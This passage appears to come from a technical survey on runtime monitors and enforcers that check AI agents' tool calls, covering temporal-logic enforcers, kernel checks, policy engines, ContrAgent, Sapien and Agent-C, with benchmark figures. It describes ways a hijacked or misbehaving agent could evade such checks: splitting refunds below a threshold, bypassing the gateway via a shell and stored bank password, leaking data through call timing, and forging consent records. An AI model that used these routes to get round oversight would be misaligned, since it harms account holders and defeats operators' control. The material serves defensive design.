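1. It receives the proposed call, gives it an identifier and a time-stamp, and looks up any facts that the rules need, such as the owner of an order.
2. It saves the monitor's state and adds the call to the trace as if it had already happened.
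3. The monitor evaluates the rules on the extended trace.
4. If a rule fails, the application restores the saved state and refuses the call. Otherwise it keeps the new state and runs the tool.
5. It records the outcome and sends the model either the result or the reason for the refusal.

The policy engine for agents in *Sapien* (2026) uses the same test, allowing a call to run only if the past calls plus the new one form the start of an allowed sequence. The application should finish steps 2 to 4 for one call before it starts on the next call, or two payments could both use the same remaining budget.

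The application should fail closed, meaning that it refuses the call if the monitor crashes or a lookup fails. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guardrail with rules written in the proof language Lean, and its correctness proof covers this error case as well as the ordinary ones.

### Keeping blocked calls out of the totals

The monitor allows event 6 of the example log only because the application restored the saved state after event 5, which removed the blocked $200 from the total. Without that step, an agent that requested the $200 payment five times would add $1,000 to the total for payments that never happened, and the monitor would then block every payment from account A until Wednesday morning.

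The application should still record blocked calls, but under another name, such as blocked_pay(A, 200), so that they don't count toward the spending total. A separate rule can then alert a supervisor after five blocked calls in an hour.

Restoring a monitor's saved state must not erase events that really happened. If a supervisor's approval shares a time-point with a blocked refund, restoring the state removes both. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2022) describes how to turn a monitor into an enforcer by saving and restoring its state. After each restore in this procedure, the monitor rereads the events it cannot block.

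### Calls that fail or time out

A payment that passes the check can still fail. If the bank rejects it, no money moves, so the amount should no longer count. The monitor can't delete an old event, but the application can record failed(id), and the formula can leave out failed payments:

```
ALWAYS FORALL a, s.
  (s <- SUM m; a  ((ONCE[0,24h) pay(a, m, id))
                   AND NOT (ONCE[0,24h) failed(id)))) IMPLIES s <= 1000
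```

The time limit on failed(id) is safe because a failure always comes after its payment, so the failure is in the window whenever the payment is.

A timeout is harder to handle because it doesn't show whether the money moved. Suppose the bank never answered the $500 request at event 3. If the monitor leaves that payment out, it calculates a total of $600 at event 5 and allows the call. But if the bank did pay the $500, the account has then paid out $1,100. The monitor should therefore count the payment until the bank's records show that it failed.

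If the bank recognises repeated identifiers, a retry after a timeout should reuse the original identifier. The bank then pays only once, and the monitor counts the two requests as one payment. If the bank doesn't recognise repeated identifiers, both payments may go through, so the retry needs a new identifier for the monitor to count them separately. A retry after a confirmed failure also needs a new identifier, because the formula would otherwise exclude the second payment along with the first.

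When the application can't tell whether an event happened, it should assume, to be safe, that the event did happen if the rule limits it, and that it did not if the event gives permission, as an approval does.

### Which rules an enforcer can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that a mechanism that watches a program and halts it before a violation can enforce only safety rules, because it has to decide when to halt from the events so far. Halting can even break a rule such as "a message eventually follows each refund", since an agent halted right after a refund never sends the message.

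Some safety rules are not enforceable either, as Basin and colleagues (2012) point out in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*. For example, an application can't enforce a rule that no customer may write to the agent more than 20 times an hour. It can count the messages, but it can't stop a customer from sending them, even by halting the agent.

Halting is also a drastic response to one bad call, because it would end the run at event 5 and prevent the legitimate payment an hour later. *Edit automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies enforcers that can also suppress a single action and let the program continue, or insert an action of their own. Later work divides events into those an enforcer can suppress, those it can cause and those it can only observe. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) generalises this division to more levels of control.

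A rule of the form "A IMPLIES B" is enforceable only if the enforcer can suppress A or cause B. For the five rules, this gives:

| Rule | What the enforcer does |
|---|---|
| Spending rule | suppresses the payment |
| Email rate rule | suppresses the email |
| Address rule | suppresses the email |
| Approval rule | suppresses the refund |
| Confirmation rule | causes the message |

The application could also insert an approval into the trace, but that would defeat the purpose of the approval rule. So the rule's author should declare approvals as events that the enforcer can only observe.

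An enforcer is sound if the resulting run always obeys the rule, and transparent if it doesn't change runs that already obey the rule. Blocking every payment would be sound for the spending rule but not transparent. Both properties are defined relative to the rule's formula, so a transparent enforcer can still cause false blocks if the formula is stricter than its author intended.

### Sending a message before the deadline

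An enforcer that could only suppress refunds would have to refuse all of them to guarantee the confirmation rule, because when the agent requests a refund, there is no way to know whether a message will follow. It is better to let the enforcer send the message itself. This requires a proactive enforcer, which can act at any time and not just in response to a call.

If the agent refunds Kim at 10:00, the enforcer stores an obligation to message Kim by 10:10. If the agent sends the message at 10:04, the enforcer deletes the obligation. Otherwise, the enforcer checks the obligation before every tick of the clock and, at 10:10, instructs the application to send a message. Waiting until the last moment gives the agent time to write a better message than the enforcer's fixed template.

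This design comes from *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024). It works only if a clock tick is longer than the enforcer's computing time, the application's processing time and two trips over the network combined. With 100 milliseconds for the enforcer, 50 for the application and 10 for each trip, the total is 170 milliseconds, so a one-second tick is long enough. If the message has to arrive within 10 minutes, the limit should be shorter, say nine minutes, to leave time for delivery. No enforcer can meet the deadline while the mail server is down, so the application should refuse refunds during an outage.

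The confirmation rule can conflict with the email rate rule. If the enforcer's message would be the sixth email in a minute, the first rule requires it and the second forbids it. To avoid such conflicts, the enforcer may either cause or suppress events with a given name within a formula, but not both. A company could give confirmation messages their own name and exempt them from the rate limit.

A proactive enforcer can also handle some rules whose violation no monitor could report. For "a message eventually follows each refund", it can choose a deadline and send the message by then. This satisfies the rule, but the enforcer is not transparent, because the agent might have sent its own message later. Hublet and colleagues prove that only safety rules have transparent enforcers.

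### Three enforcers for MFOTL

The tools EnfPoly, WhyEnf and EnfGuard enforce progressively larger parts of MFOTL. Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2025) present EnfGuard in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*.

| Tool | Formulas it can enforce | Benchmark | Measured latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnfPoly (2022) | rules that don't depend on the future | random formulas and traces | average under 0.1 ms per event |
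| WhyEnf (2024) | also obligations with a deadline | six privacy rules on a log of 5,630 events | maximum 96 ms at 51 events per second |
| EnfGuard (2025) | also functions, sums and named subformulas | 39 rules in six benchmarks | maximum under 100 ms for 34 of the rules |

EnfPoly adds about 500 lines of code to MonPoly. It requires every possible violation to include either an event that it can suppress or the absence of an event that it can cause. No program can decide whether an arbitrary formula about the past is enforceable. However, every such formula that is enforceable has an equivalent in the form that the theory behind EnfPoly requires, so an author may have to rewrite an enforceable rule but doesn't have to give it up. In tests, EnfPoly was 4 to 20 times faster than MonPoly with the save-and-restore procedure, mainly because it doesn't save and load the whole state for each event.

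WhyEnf builds on WhyMon and accepts future operators. It was tested on a log from a real system, sped up to find the highest rate at which WhyEnf could keep up. The 96-millisecond maximum was for a rule about consent, which took 20 milliseconds on average. A rule that data must be deleted within 30 days of a request has the same form as the confirmation rule. At 632 events per second, it took 0.19 milliseconds on average and 19 at most. WhyEnf rejected a seventh rule, that the system must eventually use all the data it collects, because the enforcer could prevent data use but not cause it.

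EnfGuard is the only one of the three that supports sums, which the spending and email rate rules need. It could express all 39 benchmark rules, compared with 17 for WhyEnf and 7 for EnfPoly. It couldn't keep up with one rule from the Internet Computer, and four others had maximum latencies between 102 and 392 milliseconds. The limit on server reboots, one of those four, took 2.4 milliseconds on average but 276 at worst.

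The spending rule needs a small change before EnfGuard can enforce it. The original formula restricts the total, but the enforcer can't undo the earlier payments that make up most of that total. The new version names the payment that the enforcer can block:

```
ALWAYS FORALL a, m, id, s.
  (pay(a, m, id) AND (s <- SUM n; a  ONCE[0,24h) pay(a, n, j)))
    IMPLIES s <= 1000
```

In English, the rule is that whenever the agent requests a payment from account a, the account's total for the past 24 hours, including this payment, must be at most $1,000. The email rate rule needs the same change, with send_email in place of pay.

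### Responding to a violation

**Refuse and explain.** For event 5, the application could tell the agent that account A has $100 left and another $400 will become available at 09:00. The agent can then pay less, wait or move on to other work. *LEANGUARD* returns the relevant rules and a hint, and *Think Before You Act* (2026) gives the agent feedback so that it can revise the call. Refusals can also help an agent finish its task. Reddy and colleagues found that small checks before each call can raise task success by preventing incorrect database changes that the agent could not recover from.

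An explanation can also reveal a loophole. An agent that learns that refunds above $100 need approval could split the $150 refund for order 8 into two $75 refunds, which the rule as written allows. Applying the $100 threshold to the total refunded on each order would close the loophole.

**Redirect.** The application can replace a call with a safer one. For event 7, it could save the email as a draft for an employee to review. It has to tell the agent about the change, or the agent may continue as if it had sent the email.

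**Delay.** The application can hold a sixth email until the first is 60 seconds old, which is usually harmless. Delaying a payment can cause a later one to be blocked. If the application held event 5 until 09:00, the $200 payment would go through, but the larger payment in event 6 would then bring the total to $1,100 and the monitor would block it. Delay doesn't help with the address rule, because an untrusted address stays untrusted however long the agent waits.

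**Asking a person** suits cases that depend on facts outside the trace, such as whether x@example.net belongs to a supplier. The application should record the answer as an event and check the call again before running it, since other payments may have gone through in the meantime. If a supervisor may override a limit, the formula needs an explicit exception for that call, or the monitor will block it again.

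### Where to put the check

| Place | What the check can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent program | the conversation, tool calls and results | other programs can call the same tools without it |
| Tool gateway | calls from every agent that uses the gateway | it may not know where a value came from |
| Operating-system kernel | file access, network connections and new processes | it usually can't see order numbers or amounts |

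The agent program is the easiest place to start checking calls, and it has the most context for the address rule. But an agent that can run shell commands on the same machine may be able to change or stop the check. A tool gateway is a separate service that receives calls and forwards them to the bank or the mail server. It suits the spending rule better because one account's payments may come from several conversations.

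*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) presents BPFENCE, which enforces rules inside the Linux kernel. It uses eBPF, a technology for running small, verified programs when system events occur. Under one example rule, BPFENCE kills a process that reads an SSH key, connects to port 22 and then tries to run another program. An SSH key gives access to other machines, and port 22 is the usual port for remote logins. Each step can be legitimate on its own, so a filter that looks at one system call at a time can't enforce this rule.

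A kernel check also avoids the gap between approval and execution that a check in an ordinary program leaves. After a gateway approves a command to run report.sh, for example, another process could change the file before the command starts. The kernel makes its check as part of the operation itself, using the same arguments the operation uses.

BPFENCE can block some events and only observe others, and its compiler rejects rules that try to block events it can only observe. It can't cause events, so for a rule with a deadline it can only raise an alert. It can count events in a sliding window, for example to report a process that makes more than 100 copies of itself in a second. Its memory has a fixed size, and if the table of pending deadlines fills up, it discards the least recently used entry.

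BPFENCE adds little delay. On a laptop, opening or closing a file took 1,318 nanoseconds without it. A one-clause rule added 240 nanoseconds, and a 20-clause rule added 295. A web server with a realistic policy handled 5.5% fewer requests per second. In seven case studies, BPFENCE blocked or reported every attack and left the harmless programs alone. But each study had only one attack program and one harmless one, so the results give little idea of how often false blocks would occur in practice.

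The kernel can't enforce the spending rule, because it can detect a connection to the bank but normally can't read the encrypted amount. It is more useful for preventing the agent from bypassing the gateway to reach the bank.

### Covering every route to an effect

All of these enforcers rely on complete mediation, meaning that every route to a controlled effect passes through the check. An agent with a checked pay tool may also have a shell and a file containing the bank password. It could then send a payment request directly, without changing the monitor's total. A browser logged in to the bank is another route. For email, the routes include calendar invitations and any tool that can share a document with an outside address.

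Developers should therefore start from the effects they want to control and list every way the agent could produce each one. Only the gateway should have the bank's password, and the network should accept connections to the bank only from the gateway. Galletta's proof that BPFENCE detects every violation also assumes that every relevant event reaches the monitor. An attacker could try to avoid detection by spreading the steps of an attack over several processes. BPFENCE passes a process's history on to its children, but it doesn't yet track separate processes that cooperate.

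In their work on privacy law, Hublet and colleagues turn this condition into requirements for the application. It must report every action the rules mention, and it must be able to suppress or cause the actions the enforcer controls. If a rule cannot be enforced, they suggest first giving the enforcer more control and changing the rule only if that fails. For the confirmation rule, this means giving the enforcer a way to send messages before considering a weaker rule.

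The application can normally observe calls to tools that run on the model provider's servers, but it cannot stop them. A provider's web-fetching tool can still work with the address rule if it returns the page's text, because the application can extract the addresses before the agent sends its next email. But if a rule restricts which pages the agent may fetch, the developer has to turn off the provider's tool and supply one that the application runs.

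## Guardrails that add counters and stored values to an automaton

Many agent guardrails do not use MFOTL. They start with a check on a single call and add the memory a rule needs, such as a counter, a stored argument or a copy of a customer's record.

### Policy engines that read running totals

A policy engine is a program that checks a description of a request against written rules and returns "allow" or "deny". Cedar, Amazon's language for such rules, describes a request by who makes it, the action, the resource and extra facts called the context. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends using Cedar rules at its agent gateway to set budgets per task and per day and to cap tool calls per session.

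A cap on one payment needs only the amount. For the spending rule, the application also has to put the account's recent total into the context:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.spent_24h + context.amount > 1000 };
```

At event 5 of the example log, the application supplies a total of 900 and an amount of 200, and Cedar denies the call. Cedar can't check whether that total is right. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* points out that the engine receives a value but doesn't necessarily control the records it comes from. This is the same pattern as within_limit, with Cedar in place of the automaton.

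Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit keeps some totals itself. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* describes its core package as a stateless policy engine, so the totals come from other parts of the toolkit. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) lists cost limits per task, per agent per day and per organisation per month. It also gives an example of a limit on the combined total for all agents in a 60-second window. Three agents report 40, 35 and 30 calls to an outside service, and the toolkit slows them down because the total of 105 exceeds the limit of 100.

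That limit is very close to the email rate rule if it counts emails and has a threshold of five. The application would have to report each email before sending it. The spending rule fits less well because the budgets belong to tasks, agents and organisations rather than accounts, so two agents within their own budgets could still exceed the limit for account A. A team should also check whether a "daily" budget covers the past 24 hours or resets at midnight.

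Omnigent, an open-source program that wraps coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, lets a developer define the stored state as well as the rule. *Contextual Policies in Omnigent*, by Zaharia, Nasi and colleagues, defines a policy as a function that takes the old state and a new event, then returns a decision and any changes to the state. The state can hold anything. One built-in policy records which documents the agent created in the current session and lets the agent write only to those.

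Omnigent, which is still in alpha, has a built-in cost policy that tracks what a session spends on language model calls, not payments an agent makes from a bank account. At a soft limit, the policy asks the user whether to continue. At a hard limit, it blocks the expensive model until the agent switches to a cheaper one. A developer could write the spending rule similarly by storing a list of payments for each account. But Omnigent normally keeps a policy's state separately for each session, so a payment in Monday's session would not count toward the total in Tuesday's. The spending rule would need storage that spans sessions, like that used for Omnigent's per-user daily cap on model costs.

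Another of its policies keeps a risk score that rises when the agent does something risky, such as searching the web. Above a threshold, the agent needs the user's permission to send email. If fetching a page raised the score enough, this policy would hold event 7 until the user approved it. It would also hold a routine email to a known customer, because the score records that the agent read something risky but not which addresses it found.

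### Summaries of a run

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes keeping only a few values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether an approval has occurred, and the number of steps. Each update takes constant time. The paper states that these values are enough to check its eight example policies, which is plausible because those policies are mostly yes-or-no conditions on the past. One of them requires a human approval before a high-risk agent acts outside the company. Applied to refunds, that policy would allow event 9, as the propositional approval rule does.

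Kaptein and colleagues' policies return a number from 0 to 1 instead of a verdict. If an agent has read data of sensitivity 3 on a scale up to 5, sending anything outside the company scores 0.6. The engine combines the scores p₁, p₂, … as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, so scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.8. That is the probability of breaking at least one policy only if the policies are independent and each score is a real probability. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the scores against actual violations, and that many low scores can add up to block a harmless call. For a hard limit such as the spending rule, a yes or no is easier to defend. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments. Its reference implementation comes from Kyvvu, the researchers' company.

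*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) stores whole records instead. When the agent successfully reads an order or a reservation, the system copies the result into a ledger and shows the ledger to the model at every turn. Before any call that changes something, hand-written code checks the call against the ledger and then allows it, returns it to the model with the rule it broke, or refuses it. There are 28 such checks: 12 for retail, 10 for airlines and 6 for telecoms.

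In one test run, a customer demands a refund for a basic economy ticket. The airline allows customers to cancel these tickets only within 24 hours of booking, with insurance, or if the airline itself cancelled the flight. The ledger shows the booking date and that the customer has no insurance, so the check refuses the call. The check enforces the time limit by comparing the clock with a field in a record. The approval rule could work the same way if each order had an approved_at field. The check would then need no history of approvals, because the order system would keep it.

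The ledger changes only when the agent reads something. After a payment, it still contains the old record until the agent reads the account again, so a spending check could miss the latest payments. The application could avoid this by reading the account itself before each payment. This would also include payments from other conversations, which a session counter doesn't count.

Uddin and colleagues tested three open models on customer-service tasks and found that average success on a single attempt rose by 3.4 to 7.3 percentage points. Retail improved most, with MiniMax M2.5 rising from 33.6% to 58.1%. In telecoms, single-attempt success fell for all three models, with Kimi K2.5 dropping from 90.8% to 76.5%. This may be because the simulated customer can also change records in the telecom tasks, which leaves the ledger out of date. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checks,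 because the models were also given the ledger. Single-attempt success rose for all three models in telehealth, where there were no checks.

### How ContrAgent checks a call

ContrAgent combines counters and stored values with temporal logic. Its formulas use finite-trace LTL, a version of LTL for runs that end, in which "eventually" means "before the end of the session". A formula for most of the approval rule is

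G((Call(refund) and Num(refund, amount) > 100) → Match(order, approved_order))

Call(refund) is true if the agent requests a refund, and Num reads a number from the call's arguments. Match compares an argument with a stored value, here the order that a supervisor last approved. At event 9, ContrAgent proceeds as follows:

1. It receives the proposed call refund(order 8, 150) and adds it provisionally to the trace.
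2. Ordinary code evaluates the three predicates. The call is a refund and 150 is above 100, so the first two are true. The third is false, because the stored value is order 7.
3. ContrAgent passes "true, true, false" to the formula, which these values violate.
4. It removes the call from the trace, undoes any changes to the counters and refuses the call. The agent receives the name of the rule, a short explanation and, where possible, what to do next.

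If the call had passed, the tool would have run, and ContrAgent would have checked the result before the agent saw it. But withholding a result doesn't undo what the tool has done.

The formula above needs no memory of its own because the stored order number supplies the history, but other formulas do, such as one from Xiao and colleagues that requires a policy check before any refund. In theory, ContrAgent turns such a formula into a finite automaton, but in practice it keeps the part of the formula that still has to hold. At the start, that part is "no refund until a check". A web search leaves it unchanged. A check reduces it to "true", after which refunds can go ahead. A refund without a check reduces it to "false", and ContrAgent blocks the call. The work for each call therefore doesn't grow with the length of the run.

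Each rule in ContrAgent is a contract with two parts, an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee by the agent. For example, the assumption could be that the authorisation service supplies valid data, and the guarantee that refunds stay within the authorised amount. If either part fails, the report identifies which one, so an operator knows whether to examine the service or the agent.

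A language model helps write the contracts from a policy document, choosing from the fixed list of predicates. The program then translates each formula back into English for a person to review. The checking itself uses no language model.

### ContrAgent's results on SOPBench

SOPBench tests whether customer-service agents follow a written operating procedure, which permits the customer's request in some tasks and forbids it in others. Xiao and colleagues used 40 tasks from each of the benchmark's seven domains, which include a bank, a hotel and a library. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model.

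| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the model's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The two methods that rely on a model's judgment blocked most forbidden requests, but they also refused many permitted ones. Longer procedures made this worse. With the procedure in its instructions, the agent completed 87% of permitted tasks with one or two constraints and 18% with ten or more. With ContrAgent, the completion rate stayed at 77% or above throughout. ContrAgent took a median of about 0.1 milliseconds per call for 38 to 65 contracts.

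A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, blocked only 45% of forbidden requests when it had to follow the written procedure. ContrAgent still blocked 98%, as expected, because its check doesn't depend on the agent's model. The share of completed tasks fell from 90% to 68%, because a guardrail that stops a wrong call can't supply the right one.

ContrAgent did less well on recorded runs. Xiao and colleagues applied the same contracts to 5,435 unsafe SOPBench runs by 23 models, and the contracts flagged 75.1% of them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, they flagged only 54.7% of 95 unsafe runs. Correcting the most influential predicate by hand would have raised the overall rate to only 75.4%, so the researchers attribute the misses to rules that the contracts don't cover. The contracts raised false alarms on under 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models.

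The 98% therefore applies to particular tasks and contracts, and a company with its own procedures shouldn't expect to match it without checking how many of its rules the contracts include. Two of the three researchers also work at Sponsio Labs, which has a related product, and ContrAgent was built from the company's open-source code.

### Which of the five rules ContrAgent covers

The published list of predicates covers arguments, counts and stored values, but it has no totals per account and no sliding windows.

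| Rule | What the published predicates can check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Spending rule | the size of each payment and the number of payments in the session | a total for each account over 24 hours |
| Email rate rule | the number of emails in the session and the time since an earlier event | a count for the past 60 seconds |
| Approval rule | amount, order and elapsed time, for one approved order | a list of approved orders |
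| Confirmation rule | a message as the agent's next action, or before the session ends | a 10-minute timer |
| Address rule | a new confirmation before any email that follows an untrusted page | a list of the addresses on the page |

The counter Cnt(send_email) covers the whole session, so a limit of five would block the sixth email even if the agent had sent the others hours earlier. One workaround is to use the predicate Since, which measures the time since an event, to make the agent wait at least 12 seconds after each email. Any six emails then span at least 60 seconds, so the agent can't break the email rate rule. But it also can't send two emails in quick succession, even though the rule allows that.

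The Since operator can add the 30-minute limit that the formula above leaves out of the approval rule. However, approved_order still holds only the latest approval, so ContrAgent has the same limitation as a register automaton with one register.

A contract can approximate the confirmation rule in two ways. It can require the message to be the agent's next action after a refund, in which case ContrAgent instructs the agent to send it and rejects any other action. Or it can require a message before the session ends, in which case ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end and records a violation if no message follows. Neither guarantees that the agent meets the 10-minute limit, because the agent may stop or wait, and ContrAgent evaluates its predicates only when an event arrives.

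The confirmation in the last row would stop event 7, but it would also interrupt all the other emails after event 4. For a test on AgentDojo, Xiao and colleagues added a more precise check that looks for a call's target in earlier tool outputs.

These gaps come mostly from the list of predicates, not from the design. The formal definition allows a predicate to be any deterministic function of the session's state, which includes all earlier events. A developer could add a predicate that sums an account's payments over the past 24 hours. It would need reliable timestamps, which the formal model lacks, as well as data on payments from other sessions. Its arithmetic would need the same review as the code behind within_limit.

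### Sapien's policy for each task

A company's spending limit is the same whatever the user asks for, but other limits depend on the request. For example, an agent should send money if the user asked it to pay an invoice, but not if the user asked for a summary of the inbox. Sapien, from researchers at Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, therefore has a language model write a new policy for each task.

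The model that writes the policy receives only the user's request and the tool documentation, so instructions an attacker plants in emails or web pages can't influence it. It drafts a policy, checks the draft against a list of common mistakes and produces a final version. A program then enforces the policy on every call.

The policy is a regular expression, the kind of pattern programmers use to search text, but it matches tool calls instead of letters. A dot means "then", a plus sign means "or", and an asterisk means "any number of times". Two vertical bars mean that the agent may interleave two sequences freely. The @ sign stores a call and its result under a name, which short Python functions later in the policy can refer to.

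One of the examples in *Sapien* is the request "Pay my Acme invoice". With simple names for the tools, a policy for it could be

```
list_invoices@inv . pay(vendor="Acme", amount=PREDICATE(is_due))

def is_due(amount):
    return any(i.vendor == "Acme" and i.amount == amount
               for i in inv.result)
```

Suppose the list contains an invoice from Acme for $240 and one from another supplier for $90. The policy treats the agent's possible calls as follows:

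| Proposed call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| pay Acme $240 before reading the list | block | the policy starts with list_invoices |
| list_invoices | allow | Sapien stores the result as inv |
| pay the other supplier $90 | block | the vendor must be Acme |
| pay Acme $2,400 | block | no Acme invoice in inv has this amount |
| pay Acme $240 | allow | the amount matches the stored invoice |
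| pay Acme $240 again | block | the policy has no further step |

A plain finite automaton could enforce the order and the vendor's name, because both are known when the model writes the policy. It could not check the amount, which becomes known only when the agent reads the list.

Some requests don't specify what the agent will have to do. If a user writes "do the tasks on my to-do list", the policy permits the agent to fetch the list and leaves a gap after that step. Once the agent has the list, Sapien generates a second policy from it to fill the gap. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore influence that policy, but the user has already asked the agent to follow the list.

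### Pairs of states and stored values

Sapien turns the expression into an automaton and tracks pairs, each made up of a state and the values stored on the way to it. The invoice example only ever has one pair, which starts as "before the list" with nothing stored and becomes "after the list" with inv stored.

Sapien needs several pairs when a call could belong to more than one part of the policy. Suppose the user wants the agent to forward an invoice from Acme and to answer a question from Bob. Each subtask starts with a search of the inbox, and the policy doesn't fix the search terms, because the agent might search for "Acme" or for "invoice". Sapien can't tell which search belongs to which subtask, so it keeps both possibilities:

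| Call | Active pairs afterwards |
|---|---|
| search for "Bob" | invoice search done, with inv = result 1; or Bob search done, with bob = result 1 |
| search for "Acme" | both searches done, with inv = result 1 and bob = result 2; or both done, with inv = result 2 and bob = result 1 |
| forward email 9 | invoice forwarded, with inv = result 2 and bob = result 1 |
| reply to email 7 | both subtasks done, with the same stored values |

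Email 9 is the invoice from Acme, and only the second search found it, so the forwarding step fits only one of the two pairs. Sapien discards the other. If no pair had permitted the call, Sapien would have blocked it.

The automaton has a fixed number of states, but the number of pairs can grow. If five subtasks each start with an interchangeable search, five searches leave 120 pairs, one for each way of matching searches to subtasks. Stored values can also grow, because a repeated step such as reading emails adds each result to a list. This is rarely a problem for a single request, because Sapien can discard everything once the agent finishes the task.

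### Sapien's test with a hijacked agent

AgentDojo contains 97 short tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking. Each gives the agent 11 to 28 tools. Researchers usually measure how often the agent obeys instructions planted by attackers, which depends heavily on how well the model itself resists them.

Sapien's developers assumed instead that the attacker already controls the agent and can make it propose any call, and that the attacker's text fools every language model that reads it. They then checked whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. Pairing each task with every attack goal in the same setting gave 949 cases. An attack failed if its goal needed a tool that the policy forbids. Otherwise, the developers tried a known attack sequence and had another agent search for one that the policy permits.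 They judged the remaining cases by hand.

They repeated the test on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks with more than 600 tools, for which they wrote the attack goals themselves. The baseline is a tool allowlist, a list of tools a language model considers necessary for the task. The table shows the share of attacks each kind of policy ruled out.

| Benchmark | Attack cases per model | Tool allowlist | Sapien |
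|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

Allowlists do well on AgentDojo because many of its attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. On Toolathlon, the attacks misuse tools that the task requires, so checking arguments and earlier results helps more. The comparison slightly favours Sapien because the model that wrote the allowlists had no second call to correct its draft.

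Most of the attacks that Sapien permitted, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon, depended on the meaning of a text. If the user asks for a summary by email, a policy can fix the recipient, but ordinary code can't determine whether the summary is honest. Sapien can ask a language model to judge this, though the test assumed that attackers would fool the model. Another 16% on AgentDojo used reading tools that the policy had left unrestricted, for example to visit a web address chosen by the attacker. On Toolathlon, the other 16% got through because the generated policy was looser than necessary, for instance permitting changes anywhere in a folder instead of to one file.

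Sapien slightly reduced the number of tasks agents completed. Depending on the model, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without a policy. On all of Toolathlon, the success rate with Gemini 3.8 Flash was within 4% of the unguarded agent's. On the 20-task selection, agents succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without. Typical failures came from wrong guesses about data that the policy's author could not see. For example, one policy specified "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury".

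The increase in time was larger. On AgentDojo, a task took 66 to 144 seconds on average with Sapien, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 62 without it. Writing the policy accounted for most of the difference. On Toolathlon's longer tasks, the average rose from 548 to 679 seconds. The ordinary checks took less than a millisecond per step.

### Why the policy doesn't control timing

A regular expression describes which calls may follow which. Sapien's automaton moves only when the agent makes a call, and its state records what has happened but not how long ago. In the invoice example, the automaton lets the agent pay one second or one week after reading the list, even if Acme has since withdrawn the invoice. *Sapien* notes that a hijacked agent could also leak information through the timing of permitted calls, such as by sending an email in an even minute for "yes" and an odd minute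 for "no".

For the same reason, send_email* permits any number of emails in any period. Writing out five optional emails instead would cap the total for the task, but the agent could still send them all within a second or over a whole day. The Python functions are more flexible than the expression around them. A function could refuse a refund more than 30 minutes after approval by comparing the approval time with the clock, but only if a tool returns that time in the approval record.

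Each policy also covers just one task. If a user asks for a $600 payment from account A in the morning and another in the afternoon, both policies are correct and both payments match the user's requests, but together the payments break the spending rule. The company needs a separate monitor that checks each payment against that rule after Sapien has allowed it and keeps its totals from one task to the next.

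## Guardrails that check first-order or metric logic directly

Agent-C, AgentLTL and Maris are guardrails whose rule languages have variables, so a rule can require an approval and a refund to be for the same order. Agent-C passes each proposed call to a constraint solver, AgentLTL evaluates formulas with its own short program, and Maris runs the monitor MonPoly.

### Agent-C's use of a solver

In Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues developed, most of the approval rule is

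```
Before(refund(order = o1, amount = m), m > 100,
       approve(order = o2), o1 == o2)
```

In English, the rule is that an approval of the same order must come before any refund above $100. Agent-C translates this into first-order logic, with variables for positions in the trace:

```
FORALL t. (tool(t) = refund AND amount(t) > 100) IMPLIES
  EXISTS u. u < t AND tool(u) = approve AND order(u) = order(t)
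```

The 30-minute limit is missing because u < t compares positions, and the language has no clock.

When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and gives the trace and the rule to Z3, a constraint solver. A constraint solver looks for values that make a set of formulas true together, or shows that there are none. Here, the unknown values are the calls still to come. If Z3 finds a way to continue the run that obeys the rule, Agent-C allows the call. At event 9 of the example log, the rule requires an earlier approval of order 8. The trace contains no such approval, and later calls cannot add one at an earlier position, so Agent-C rejects the refund.

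Agent-C can act as an anticipatory monitor because it considers how a run could continue. For example, if one rule requires a message about each refunded order and another bans messages about order 8, Agent-C would reject a refund of order 8 immediately.

Z3 can't decide every formula with quantifiers, and Kamath and colleagues limited each check to two minutes. Agent-C allows a call only if Z3 finds a compliant continuation, so it refuses the call when a check times out. This is safe but can block a compliant call.

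The solver's work grows with the trace because every call adds facts to the formula and Agent-C never drops old ones. The solver may have to compare a new refund with every earlier approval. If it started afresh each time, ten times as many refunds and approvals would mean a hundred times as many pairs to compare. Z3's incremental mode reduces this by reusing earlier work. MonPoly avoids the problem for the approval rule by keeping only the last 30 minutes of approvals. Kamath and colleagues timed whole tasks, not the solver alone. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without it. The tasks were customer-service conversations, so these times don't show how Agent-C would perform in a run lasting weeks.

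The trace also has to contain real approvals. In the tests, a tool named action_confirmed recorded the customer's consent, and a cancellation required an earlier confirmation of the same order. But the agent calls this tool, so a hijacked agent could record consent that the customer never gave. For the approval rule, the application should record the event when the supervisor approves the order.

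### Steering the model towards another call

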